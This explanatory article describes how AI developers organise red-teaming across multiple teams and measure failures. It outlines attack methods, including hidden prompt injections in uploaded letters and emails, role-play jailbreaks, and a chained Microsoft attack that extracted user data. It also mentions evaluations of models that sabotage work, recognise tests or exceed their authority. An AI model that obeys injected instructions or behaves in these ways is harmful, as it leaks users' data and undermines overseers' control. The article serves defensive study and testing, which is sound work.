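# Red-teaming an AI model with several internal teams that have different goals

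## What is a red team's objective, and what does it mean to run several teams?

Red-teaming an AI model means deliberately trying to make it fail, so that its developer learns of the failures before anyone else does. Red-teamers write prompts, upload files, play roles or attack the surrounding software, and record whatever goes wrong. A developer can give this work to one team or to several, each looking for something different. Google reported using several teams for the first version of Gemma, its family of open-weight language models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). In the 2024 model card, which describes the model's training, tests and limits, Google wrote that the teams each had "different goals and human evaluation metrics".

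The sentence appears again, word for word, in Google's card for Gemma 2 and in two cards from 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 model card* and Google's *Gemma 3n model card*. It is missing from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the card for the largest model of the 2026 generation, which has only a line about automated and human evaluations. The safety section of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) does not mention red-teaming either. These omissions are only weak evidence that the practice stopped. Both documents state that Gemma 4 underwent the same safety evaluations as Gemini, Google's proprietary model family, and Google's guidance for developers, which draws on a Gemini technical report, lists red-teaming among the evaluations to run. But the guidance dates from November 2024, so it is unclear whether several teams attacked Gemma 4.

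None of the cards gives the number of teams, their goals or what any one of them found. The cards for Gemma 1 and 2 list four categories of testing: content safety, representational harms (such as stereotyping), memorisation of training data, and large-scale harms such as help with chemical or biological weapons. Google does not link these categories to the teams, and two of them do not need a red team, because representational harms are tested with academic benchmarks and memorisation with automated tests.

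Red-team results are also pooled. For Gemma 2, Google published figures on fixed tests in some detail, reporting that the 27-billion-parameter model solved 34 of 76 hacking challenges in one public set and 1 of 13 in an internal one. For the red teams, it gave no figures and said only that results across all categories fell "within acceptable thresholds". The only clue to the teams' goals is Google's description of the red-teaming as testing "relevant content policies". Read strictly, that phrase means every team was looking for forbidden content of some kind, which would exclude a team that hunted for software vulnerabilities.

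### Red-teaming, structured evaluation and adversarial testing

*AI red teaming tradecraft* (Brunner, Fabian and colleagues, 2023), a talk by Google and DeepMind staff at the hacker conference DEF CON, traces the term "red team" to the US military, where it means a trained group that gives an organisation an "independent capability" to keep challenging its own plans and operations. In cybersecurity, the term refers to exercises that emulate realistic attacks. For AI, the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) broadly defines red teaming as a "structured process for probing AI systems" to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to the infrastructure. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

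A structured evaluation, by contrast, is a fixed set of test inputs scored in a fixed way. CrowS-Pairs, one of the sets behind Gemma's published scores, has 1,508 examples covering nine types of bias, including race, religion and age. Running it the same way on two models gives comparable scores, but it cannot reveal a failure that none of its examples provokes. In *Evaluate model and system for safety*, the guidance mentioned above, Google also warns that very capable models reach accuracy close to 99% on some benchmarks, after which the score no longer tracks progress.

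In the same guidance, Google describes red-teaming as "less structured" than its other evaluations. The apparent conflict with the Forum's definition is mostly a difference in wording, because a developer can plan who attacks what, for how long and how they write up the results, while leaving the attacks themselves open. For example, a red-teamer who gets a partial refusal can rephrase the request and try again, which a fixed test set doesn't allow.

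Because of that freedom, red-team findings do not show how often ordinary users will run into the failures. Microsoft drew this conclusion from its work on Bing Chat, its first product built on OpenAI's GPT-4. According to the Frontier Model Forum's published account, weekly red-teaming sprints could not replace measurement at scale, but Microsoft used the failures they uncovered as seeds for its measurement datasets.

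Google's use of the term "red teaming" has changed. In a 2023 talk, Brunner and colleagues reserved it for simulating a whole attack from end to end, such as a crime group's coordinated attempt to get past a machine-learning filter against abuse. They used "adversarial testing" for prompting a model for toxic or biased text, one attack at a time and with one safety policy in view. By November 2024, the company's guidance instead described red-teaming as a form of adversarial testing. Google (2025) then distinguished security-focused red-teaming, which simulates real-world attacks, from content-focused red-teaming, which looks for potential vulnerabilities and issues. Much of what the 2023 talk excluded from red-teaming therefore seems to count now as content-focused red-teaming. All of it is red-teaming in the broad sense of deliberately trying to make a system fail. The narrower 2023 usage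 still matters for reading the Gemma cards, because under it, teams that test content policies would be doing adversarial testing.

### The parts of an objective

A red team's objective is its brief, which specifies whose attack to imitate, which harm to look for, which part of the system to test, how much access and time the team has, and what counts as success. Two teams can differ in any one of these and share the rest.

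Brunner and colleagues ask who the attacker is and what goals and capabilities the attacker has. They also assume that attackers act rationally and economically, so a team that imitates one should prefer an easy route through the surrounding software to an ingenious one through the model. Some objectives involve no attacker. The same talk sorts threats into levels, and at the lowest the model itself doesn't behave as its developer or users intend, as when it gives biased or false answers. A team testing for bias may therefore do best to imitate an ordinary person asking an ordinary question. At the next level, the user attacks, for instance with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training). At the highest, an outsider compromises the model and turns it against the user, perhaps to steal the user's data.

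The same adversary can seek different harms. A malicious user might want to generate hateful text, extract personal data that the model memorised in training, or run up so much computation that the service goes down. Google's guidance divides security attacks into those on integrity, privacy and availability, and sets these beside the social harms that its safety policies define.

A red team also needs to decide what to attack. According to the Frontier Model Forum's account of Microsoft's red-teaming, more than 20 specialists first probed the raw GPT-4 model, without any Microsoft safeguards, to find as many kinds of risk as they could. Later, more than 50 worked on Bing Chat with its safeguards in place. They already had the list of risks from the raw model but still found new ones, because many risks depend on the application around a model. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 without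 safety filters, so the results are more informative about the models than about any product that someone builds on them. Teams can also target training data and downloaded components, because an attacker can tamper with either before the system is finished.

Access and time determine how thoroughly a team can test a model. In its 2023 work on biological weapons, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with leading biosecurity experts. It taught them how to jailbreak its models and gave them a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools of its public service. A developer could reasonably want both a team with this kind of access, to learn what the model is able to do, and a team limited to the public product, to learn what an outsider can get out of it.

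The last element is the success criterion, which was stricter in the same Anthropic project than it is in policy testing. Anthropic held that one alarming answer is not enough to cause real-world harm, because a model would have to supply precise and reliable information across a series of tasks. A team testing a ban on hate speech needs only one hateful reply to succeed. If both teams spent an afternoon on the same model, the hate speech team might record dozens of successes and the Anthropic team none, even if the model were no safer in the second area than in the first.

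### One chatbot, three objectives

Suppose an airline runs a chatbot that can answer questions, look up bookings, read documents customers upload, and grant vouchers for delays. The airline assigns three red teams to test it.

One team's objective is to steal a customer's data. It imitates an outsider, and its inputs look like fraud. For example, it might call claiming to be a passenger's husband, or send a complaint letter with a hidden line that tells the chatbot to add the last customer's itinerary to its summary. The team succeeds if the chatbot reveals any detail about another person.

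Another team tries to make the chatbot break the airline's written content policy, which bans hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions. The team imitates a hostile user, trying role-play, deliberate misspellings and made-up professional reasons for its requests, and it succeeds if the chatbot gives a single forbidden reply.

The remaining team looks for unequal treatment of groups, and it doesn't pose as anyone hostile. It sends the same polite complaint about a delay several hundred times, changing only the customer's name or dialect, and compares the compensation the model offers. The team succeeds if it finds a difference between groups that is too large to be explained by chance.

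| The chatbot's reply | Data-theft team | Content-policy team | Equal-treatment team |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ms Lindqvist is now on the 14:10 flight", sent to a stranger | Failure | No failure | No failure, unless such leaks hit some groups more than others |
| A joke with an ethnic slur, told inside a role-play | No failure | Failure | Open until the team has asked for the same joke about other groups |
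| "Please send your receipts before I offer a voucher" | No failure | No failure | Failure, if customers with other names systematically got vouchers without receipts |

The request for receipts is courteous and leaks nothing. The problem shows only when the reply is compared with several hundred others, so a person who reads it on its own can't see it. The data-theft team would have discarded this reply if it had come across it, so the teams differ in what they count as a failure as well as in the prompts they write.

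A failure is any system behaviour that is unacceptable under at least one team's criteria. Coverage is the share of the system's failures that testing has found, and overlap is the set of failures that more than one team found. Suppose the airline's chatbot has 50 failures. The data-theft team finds 8, the content-policy team 12 and the equal-treatment team 5, and 3 of these failures appear on two teams' lists. The teams have then found 22 distinct failures, with an overlap of 3 and a coverage of 44%. The airline would know the number of distinct failures and the overlap, but it could not calculate the coverage because it would not know the total number of failures.

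We should expect small overlap between teams with different objectives, so small overlap does not by itself show that their work was thorough or careless. Adding an objective also enlarges the set of behaviours that count as failures. Before the airline set up its equal-treatment team, the request for receipts did not count as a failure under any team's criteria. Coverage can therefore drop on the day a developer adds a team, even though the teams have found no fewer failures than before.

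### Several teams, and what "independent" means

At minimum, the Gemma sentence means that two or more groups each had their own objective and their own way of judging success. The Frontier Model Forum reports that for GPT-4, OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals from fields as different as chemistry, law and education. Such a range of expertise does not necessarily involve separate teams or separate standards of success. The number of teams also need not match the number of objectives, since one team can work through three objectives in turn and two teams can pursue the same one. Any benefit of "several teams" could therefore come from the extra people, the extra objectives or both.

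Developers often add that such teams are independent, which can mean quite different things. It can mean that the team does not report to the people whose model it attacks, so nobody with a launch deadline can tell it to stop. Google DeepMind describes a similar arrangement for Gemma 3, though for structured evaluations rather than red-teaming. It runs "assurance evaluations" separately from the model's developers and reports the results to a Responsibility & Safety Council as part of the release review. The developers get only high-level findings and never see the prompts, which keeps them from tuning the model to the test.

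Independence can also mean that the red teams do not see one another's findings, so that one team's early success doesn't lead the others to try the same approach. A separate reporting line doesn't ensure this, since two teams outside the development group may still share a chat channel. Organisational independence consists of independence from both the developers and other teams' findings.

Statistical independence is a claim about results: that one team has missed a failure tells nothing about whether another team will miss it. Much hangs on this. If each of two teams misses a fifth of the failures present and their misses are statistically independent, both together miss one in 25. If they miss the same ones, both together miss one in five, and the second team has added nothing. (Probability theory has a formula for the cases in between.)

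Organisational independence does not ensure that red teams find different failures. Two teams that have never met will still tend to overlook the same things if they have read the same published jailbreaks, hired from the same profession and received the same policy document. Language can also be a shared limit. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its evaluations of Gemma 3 included only English-language prompts. Five separately managed teams that all tested only in English would all miss a failure that appears only when someone writes in Portuguese.

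Sharing findings can also reduce the overlap between teams, because a team that reads another's list can skip what has already been covered and spend its hours elsewhere. This may well raise coverage. The results are still not statistically independent, because a failure that one team has found is now less likely to be on the other's list. A developer that wants to find the most failures for its money may prefer sharing, but it loses some indication of how many failures are left to find, which it could have gotten from the overlap between teams that hadn't talked.

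## How do AI developers divide red-teaming among internal teams?

Google divides its red-teaming mainly by type of harm. One team imitates attackers who want to break into systems or steal data, and another tries to get products to generate content that Google's policies forbid. Microsoft gives both jobs to a single team. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have published more about what they test than about who does the testing, so it is harder to tell how they divide the work.

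### Google's teams

By 2023, Google had several red teams. One speaker in the DEF CON talk by Brunner and colleagues led the company's security, privacy and machine-learning red teams, and another led a separate "red/blue" team at DeepMind (red teams attack, blue teams defend). The speakers matched the teams to what was being tested. For a model that customers reach through a programming interface, they thought an ordinary security red team might be enough. For a model still in development, the security red team would attack the infrastructure and supply chain, the machine-learning red team would join the research to anticipate threats, and the model itself would go through adversarial testing. They thought only a product with a model built into it needed the full combination.

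Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (February 2025) describes a simpler division between an AI Red Team focused on security and a Content Adversarial Red Team (CART) focused on content.

Fabian, who directs red-teaming at Google, and Rosenblatt (2026) describe the AI Red Team's planning process in *How Google Does It*. The team first chooses an attacker to imitate, such as a state hacking group, a criminal, a hacktivist or a malicious insider, then works out what that attacker would target and how they would reach it. Real attacks on AI systems have so far been rare, so the team can't simply copy past breaches. It also draws on Google's threat-intelligence units, DeepMind's research on attacks, and the Trust and Safety team's content red-teaming, and it sets aside attacks that are still too theoretical to carry out.

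Google's AI Red Team uses methods that include prompt attacks, extracting or poisoning training data, planting a backdoor in a model and stealing the model. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that the vast majority of AI security issues appear only after a developer has built the model into a product that can act or read sensitive information. The team therefore works mostly on products and the systems behind them. Some of its attacks first require access to Google's internal network, which the company's traditional red team may help it gain.

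In these exercises, the team may attack only systems that Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns and manages. It may not bribe or threaten anyone, and it uses synthetic accounts so that it never touches real customer data. It also logs everything it does. Google's defenders use the log to tell an exercise from a real attack. Afterwards they use it to check what they detected and what they missed, so the exercise tests the defenders and their alarms as well as the model.

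Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes CART's work as unstructured testing by human specialists, meant to uncover unexpected risks in areas that include child safety and content safety. CART's members imitate malicious people who misuse a product rather than break into it. CART probably does the Trust and Safety content red-teaming that Fabian and Rosenblatt mention, although they don't name the team.

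Google counted over 150 CART exercises in total by February 2025. A year later, it reported over 350 in 2025 alone, covering text, audio, images, video and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software). CART's pace has clearly risen, but Google doesn't define an exercise, which could be an afternoon testing a chatbot or a month testing a browser agent. The count is therefore little help in judging how thoroughly CART tested anything.

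Google also automates part of the work. According to Google's *Advancing AI safely and responsibly*, an "internal Gemini team" constantly attacks Gemini to find security weaknesses. Google credits this with much better protection against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read. The phrase suggests that the team works close to the model's developers, which would speed up repairs but make it less independent than a separate department. Google built another automated system for the Gemini agent in the Chrome browser. Security researchers write a varied first set of attacks, and language models expand on them, with priority for attacks that are broad or would do the most damage.

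The 2026 report adds a Novel AI Testing team, which Google formed to evaluate new kinds of system at scale. The team's work covers advanced agents and Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini use a customer's own data, among other systems. Google describes this work as evaluation, so the team may do little open-ended attacking. Its existence still suggests that Google sometimes divides testing by how new a product is as well as by type of harm.

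These teams find problems, but other people decide whether to release a model. Google states that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while applications go through central expert reviews and further forums. In the 2025 report, Google described executive reviewers who assess evaluation results, remaining risks and safeguards before a launch decision. It doesn't explain how a finding from CART or the AI Red Team reaches these reviewers, or whether either team can delay a launch. The heads of Trust & Safety at Google and Responsibility at Google DeepMind jointly announced the latest report in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), so at least two parts of the company share the responsibility.

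Google hasn't said which of these teams attacked Gemma. The AI Red Team seems unlikely, because Fabian and Rosenblatt consider a model on its own an unattractive target except to attackers who want to steal its weights, and Gemma's weights are already public. CART fits the Gemma cards' mention of content policies much better. Google sometimes writes of "CART teams", so the several teams in the Gemma sentence may have been groups within CART, perhaps one working on child safety and another on dangerous instructions. If that guess is right, the Gemma teams' goals differed less from each other than CART's goals differ from the AI Red Team's.

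### Microsoft's single team

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, building on earlier red-teaming at the company. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team's work expanded. At first the team looked for traditional security vulnerabilities and for inputs that made older machine-learning models misclassify things, and in 2021 it still concentrated on application security. As Microsoft added language models to its products, the team continued its security testing but increasingly also tested for what the company calls responsible AI harms, such as hate speech or content that encourages self-harm. By October 2024 it had completed more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products.

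The team describes all its work with one template. Each operation has a system under test, an actor the team imitates, the actor's techniques, a weakness that lets the attack succeed, and an impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate it with an assistant that summarises email. The actor is a scammer who sends a message containing a hidden instruction. The weakness is that language models often fail to separate their operator's instructions from the text they process. The assistant then shows the user a malicious link, and the impact may be stolen data or malware on the user's computer. The template also works for an ordinary user who gets a harmful reply without trying to, because it doesn't assume the actor is hostile. Impacts fall under security or safety, and one operation can look for both.

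The team plans an operation by first considering what harm the system could cause, given what it can do and where people will use it. For example, a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of biology may not need a test for help with biological weapons. The team then works backwards to how someone could cause the harm. To keep up with the number of products, the team automates some of its attacks with PyRIT, a tool that Microsoft built and released publicly.

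This combined team handles both security and social harms, but it shares the work with other parts of Microsoft. The company's Office of Responsible AI helps define the categories of harmful content. The red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the staff and money to fix what it finds.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) divides the company's red-teaming by domain. In what it calls Policy Vulnerability Testing, Anthropic worked with outside specialists to test for breaches of its usage policy on subjects such as child safety, election integrity and radicalisation. Its Trust & Safety team also attacked the Claude 3 models with images and text before their release. A second line of work covered national security threats, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI. For this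 work, outside testers attacked either the public version of Claude or a non-commercial version with different safeguards, depending on the threat.

Anthropic turned the findings from these open-ended attacks into structured evaluations that it could repeat on later models. Experts first described a threat and probed the model by hand, then gradually standardized their prompts as they learned what worked. Anthropic then had a language model write hundreds or thousands of variations. A team's attacks may therefore still influence the tests on models released months after the team finishes.

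The best 2026 account of who reports to whom comes from the blogger thezvi, whose *Claude Opus 4.6* describes a four-step chain for that model. A Takeoff Intel team evaluates specific capabilities, and the Alignment Stress Testing team reviews and criticises the result. The case then goes to a Responsible Scaling Officer and finally to the chief executive, who in thezvi's sarcastic phrase "decides whatever he wants". Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team has a different kind of goal from any of Google's teams. In this step it looks for faults in the first team's evidence, such as a test that was too easy, and it deals with the model's own failures only if the first team missed them because of such faults.

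Anthropic's system cards, its equivalent of model cards, group tests by subject. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists tests of safeguards, of honesty and safety in agents, and of dangerous capabilities, along with a broad "alignment assessment". This assessment looks for misaligned behaviour, or behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intends, including tests of the model's ability to sabotage work and checks for signs that it recognises a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 groups high-stakes misalignment with chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research. All three fall under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for deciding what safeguards a more capable model needs.

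A release can also include several configurations of one model to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Red-teamers who attacked only Fable would learn little about what the underlying model can do in those fields.

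OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how its internal teams direct outside red-teamers. The internal teams set the first priorities from what they know of a model's capabilities, and these priorities determine whom OpenAI recruits. The outside red-teamers later refine or widen the priorities. After a campaign, OpenAI decides whether each example breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one, so policy writers may have to revise the policies in response to the red team's findings.

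OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, focuses on tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes internal and external jailbreak testing for misuse, and regression tests to check that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work. For security, OpenAI attacks the model with direct and indirect prompt injections. Much of this work is automated, with attacker models such as GPT-Red writing the prompts. The company's Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, governs the tests of hacking ability. OpenAI's overview of Astra's safety doesn't name the team behind any of these tests.

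OpenAI also trains its models on attacks that its attacker models generate, which makes those attackers less useful for testing. It therefore took half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak evaluations from an attacker whose output it had kept out of Astra's training data. It also tested with attackers that adapt over several turns of a conversation. It held these out of training too, and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against. Holding some attackers out of training resembles keeping departments independent of each other.

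OpenAI tests for misaligned behaviour at a separate stage. It now requires what it calls blocking alignment evaluations before its own staff may use an Astra model. A period of restricted use follows before the model becomes widely available inside the company as a coding agent. An internal red team or evaluation group can thus inform a decision made well before public release. The evaluations come this early because an agent that exceeds its authority can do damage inside the company that built it. In its account of this process, OpenAI doesn't say who runs the blocking evaluations or who can overrule them.

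Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, lists two teams as its authors, the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and the "AI Security Team" (MSL is Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that built the model). The July evaluation report for Muse Spark 1.1 lists the same two teams (Meta, 2026). The first team's name suggests that it tests for dangerous capabilities, misuse and misaligned behaviour, while the second team handles security. However, the bylines alone don't show who did what, and the two teams may have worked together on every chapter.

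The Muse Spark report treats the objectives separately. Its preparedness assessment covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which is the risk that people can no longer oversee or correct an AI system. The report then gives red-team results on jailbreaks, misuse of agents and prompt injection, before covering the model's general behaviour and the safety of its content. Meta ran some tests on Muse Spark alone and others on Meta AI, the assistant built on it, and applied the same content policy to both.

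Meta used the preparedness work to help decide whether to launch Muse Spark. It concluded that without safeguards the model probably reached its "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons, and its rules allowed release only after safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta treated the agent test results as a baseline for future products, because most of the tests assumed that an attacker could exploit tools the user had connected, and Meta AI did not yet let users connect tools.

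### The arrangements side by side

The table describes teams where developers have named them and lines of work where they have not. "Undisclosed" means that the developer did not specify the detail in its description of the work.

| Team or line of work | Objective | Part of the system tested | People and tools | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: AI Red Team | Compromise AI systems as a realistic attacker would | Mostly products and the infrastructure behind them | Security and AI specialists, threat intelligence | Security repairs, research and investment; role in launches undisclosed |
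| Google: CART | Elicit harmful content and find unexpected risks | Products and models, in all major media; agents | Human specialists with AI tools | Repairs before launch; power to delay a launch undisclosed |
| Google: automated red-teaming of Gemini | Find security weaknesses, especially to indirect prompt injection | Gemini, including when it uses tools | A Gemini team with automated attacks | Strengthening the model; role in launches undisclosed |
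| Microsoft: AI Red Team | Find security failures and social harms | Models and complete products | One mixed team, with PyRIT | Repairs by product teams; role in launches undisclosed |
| Anthropic: Policy Vulnerability Testing (2024) | Find breaches of the usage policy | Claude; exact versions undisclosed | Anthropic staff and outside specialists | Safeguards and later automated tests |
| Anthropic: capability evaluation (Opus 4.6) | Measure dangerous capabilities, then challenge the evidence | The model; safeguards in place undisclosed | Takeoff Intel and Alignment Stress Testing teams | Release, by way of the Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive |
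| OpenAI: jailbreak and prompt-injection tests | Obtain harmful help or redirect an agent | Mainly the model without production safeguards | Attacker models, internal and outside testers; team names undisclosed | Further training and repairs before release |
| OpenAI: blocking alignment evaluations | Detect misaligned behaviour | Astra models before internal use | Undisclosed | Whether OpenAI's staff may use the model |
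| Meta: Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team; AI Security Team | Assess dangerous capabilities, misuse, prompt injection and misaligned behaviour | Muse Spark and the Meta AI assistant | Automated attacks, fixed tests and outside testers; split between the teams undisclosed | Launch, and safeguards for future agents |

The last column has the most gaps because developers readily describe what their red teams attack but say much less about whether the person who receives the findings also wants the model released on time. An outsider therefore can't infer much about a team's organisational independence from its separate name and budget. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic's reporting chain ends with the chief executive, who is responsible for revenue as well as safety.

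### Separate teams or one combined team

The most obvious reason for separate teams is that the work requires different skills. Moving unnoticed through a company's internal network takes different training from judging whether a reply breaks a child-safety policy, and few people do both well. Some of the work also takes much longer. CART averaged about one exercise a day in 2025, which would be hard for people who also spend weeks infiltrating internal systems.

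A separate team also protects work on its objective when another becomes more urgent. In a combined team, testing for hate speech takes time away from testing for data theft, and a manager has to set the balance. Annual figures from Bullwinkel and colleagues show that Microsoft's balance shifted considerably between 2021 and 2024. That shift was probably sensible, since the products had changed too. But a company with a separate security team could have added people to work on social harms without deciding how much security work to give up, though it would still have had to pay for the extra staff.

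Separate teams can also give a second opinion. The reviewers at Anthropic may notice that the first team gave up too early or read too much into a low score, mistakes that are hard to notice in one's own work. This depends on the second team being free to disagree, and giving it a different brief matters more than putting it in a different department.

AI developers have a further reason to divide red-teaming, because they train models on the attacks that red teams find. If an attacker succeeds less often after this training, the model resists that attacker's methods but may not resist others. To find out, the developer needs a second source of attacks that are kept out of the training data. A single red team can't provide them if all its successful attacks are used for training. The second source doesn't have to be a team of people, since OpenAI uses held-out attacker models.

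The first drawback of separate teams is that they can duplicate each other's work. At Google, the AI Red Team uses prompt attacks, the Gemini team automates indirect prompt injection attacks, Chrome's agent has its own automated attacker, and CART runs exercises on agents. These groups could easily spend time on the same weakness. Google reports that its teams share information, but it doesn't report how they divide up the prompts or the products. Overlap can still help to estimate how many failures remain, but this is harder when the overlap is unplanned, because nobody may have recorded which team knew what.

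Handovers between teams do more harm when they fail, because a serious flaw can go unnoticed. Suppose the content-policy team at the airline from the earlier example discovers that its chatbot ignores its rules when a customer claims to be testing the system. The team gets only a mild swear word out of it and records a minor failure. The same claim might also make the chatbot display another passenger's booking, but the content-policy team has no reason to test for that, and the data-theft team never sees the report. A combined team would be more likely to test for it, because the person who found the trick would also be looking for leaks. Separate teams can do so too if they share their attack methods as well as the harmful replies.

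Microsoft's experience is the best published argument for combining skills. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which the team used prompts in a less common language to identify a product's internal functions, used an indirect prompt injection to generate a script that ran those functions, and then executed the script to extract private user data. The team might have stopped after the first step if it had tested only the model, and might never have started if it had examined only conventional software. Fabian and Rosenblatt at Google argue from the same premise, observing that attackers "don't care about organizational boundaries". Google runs joint exercises between two standing teams, whereas Microsoft has one team carry out the whole attack.

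Both arguments support combining knowledge of AI with knowledge of ordinary computer security. They give much weaker support for having one team test for both hate speech and data theft. Microsoft's chained attack ended in data theft, and a team working only on security could have carried it out if it had good AI skills. The case for including social harms has to rest on shared methods, since one jailbreak may serve both purposes, and on the convenience of a single template for product teams that must fix both kinds of failure. These are real advantages, but a shared record of attacks would provide much of the first without merging the teams.

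The choice should therefore depend on what the developer is releasing. For an agent that can read private files and send messages, close cooperation between AI and security specialists seems more important than clearly separating their goals, because the worst failures may involve both. An open-weight model such as Gemma, released on its own, comes with no customer database or company network for an attacker to reach. Failed handovers between teams that test different kinds of content would do little harm there, as long as the teams share the jailbreaks that worked.

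## How does each team decide what counts as a failure?

Google didn't name the metrics that Gemma's red teams used, but most of the metrics red teams report fall into six kinds. The kind a team chooses determines who judges an output, what scale they use, and which failures aren't counted.

### The main measures

A team that tests content usually reports a policy violation rate, which is the share of the model's replies that break a written policy. A trained rater or another model marks each reply as a violation or not. The rate doesn't measure severity, so a swear word counts as much as instructions for poisoning a reservoir. It also leaves out any harm that the policy's writers didn't anticipate.

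The rate can also be high when little is wrong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) looks at 160 prompts that other researchers had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten concerned political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of these would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering the other two would not.

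The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce a failure under a stated criterion. A person, a model, or a simple program that searches the reply for phrases such as "I cannot" can judge each attempt. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 used this rate. Only five of the papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition.

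The success rate also depends on how many tries count as one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another on 31%. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 replies to each request and scored the one that looked most harmful. For the second, they generated only one reply. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply per try, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent the 160 requests without a jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, with its randomness turned up. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests.

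A harmfulness grade records differences in severity that a yes-or-no answer misses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses five levels, from an explained refusal at 1 to full compliance without reservations at 5, and treats 3 and above as harmful. Its raters graded the model's willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still get a 5. Wan and colleagues decided whether a reply's content had to be usable based on the type of request. For weapons or hacking, a reply succeeded if the model agreed and gave steps, even if they might not work, but fake news had to be plausible enough to do harm.

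A team that grades replies on a scale also has to choose a cutoff for what counts as a failure. Wan and colleagues had a model grade one set of replies from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when they counted grades of 3 and above, and 1.3% when they counted only the top grade.

Security teams rank a flaw by what an attacker gains from it and how hard it is to exploit. For ordinary software, many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An analyst records factors such as whether the attack works over the internet, whether the attacker needs an account, and how badly the attack damages the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula then turns these answers into a score. Google's guidance to developers lists nine classes of vulnerability in AI systems but gives no scale for ranking them. CVSS has no obvious way to account for a prompt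 injection that works one time in twenty. It also gives a score of zero to harm that involves no security breach, such as an insult to a customer.

When a developer worries that a model will help someone build a weapon, it asks specialists how much a reply would add to what a wrongdoer could already get from a textbook or a search engine. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests asking whether the model changes the risk through speed, accuracy, cost or the expertise a person needs. Few people can answer that, and Ahmad and colleagues expect raters to need more knowledge as models improve. The measure also leaves out harm that takes no expertise, such as a cruel message to a teenager.

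An equal-treatment team reports a difference between groups, so a chatbot that treats everyone equally badly gets a perfect result. Measuring the difference takes many replies. Suppose the airline's team from the earlier example sends 200 complaints under names common in one group and 200 under names common in another, and about a third of the customers get vouchers. The gap must reach nine or ten percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The team could easily miss a real gap of five points, which would deny vouchers to thousands of people a year at an airline that gets a million complaints.

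### Two hundred transcripts, three measures

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer runs the same 100 attacks on two versions of a model, A and B, which gives 200 transcripts. Raters check whether each reply breaks the content policy and grade its harmfulness from 0 to 4. Specialists then read the replies that broke the policy and decide which ones would help a wrongdoer.

Version A breaks the policy 30 times. The raters give a grade of 1 to 24 insults and a grade of 2 to six dry technical answers about breaking into computers. Version B breaks the policy 12 times. The raters give a grade of 3 to three threats and a grade of 4 to nine lurid sets of weapon instructions. The specialists find that four of A's technical answers would help a real intruder, while only one of B's sets of weapon instructions would work.

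| Measure | Version A | Version B | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violation rate | 30% | 12% | B |
| Average harmfulness (0 to 4) | 0.36 | 0.45 | A |
| Replies that give real help | 4% | 1% | B |

The ranking reverses twice. The policy raters count A's many insults in full, the graders discount them, and the specialists ignore them and find that B's alarming recipes are mostly useless. The cutoff also matters, because a team that counted only grades of 3 and above would report 0% for A and 12% for B. A developer worried about serious misuse should care most about the specialists' result, but with 100 attacks on each version, a gap between four and one could easily be due to chance, so running more attacks would be better than releasing B on that evidence.

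Tone can mislead graders. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes harm ratings that differed by 100 points between prompts with the same dangerous meaning but different wording.

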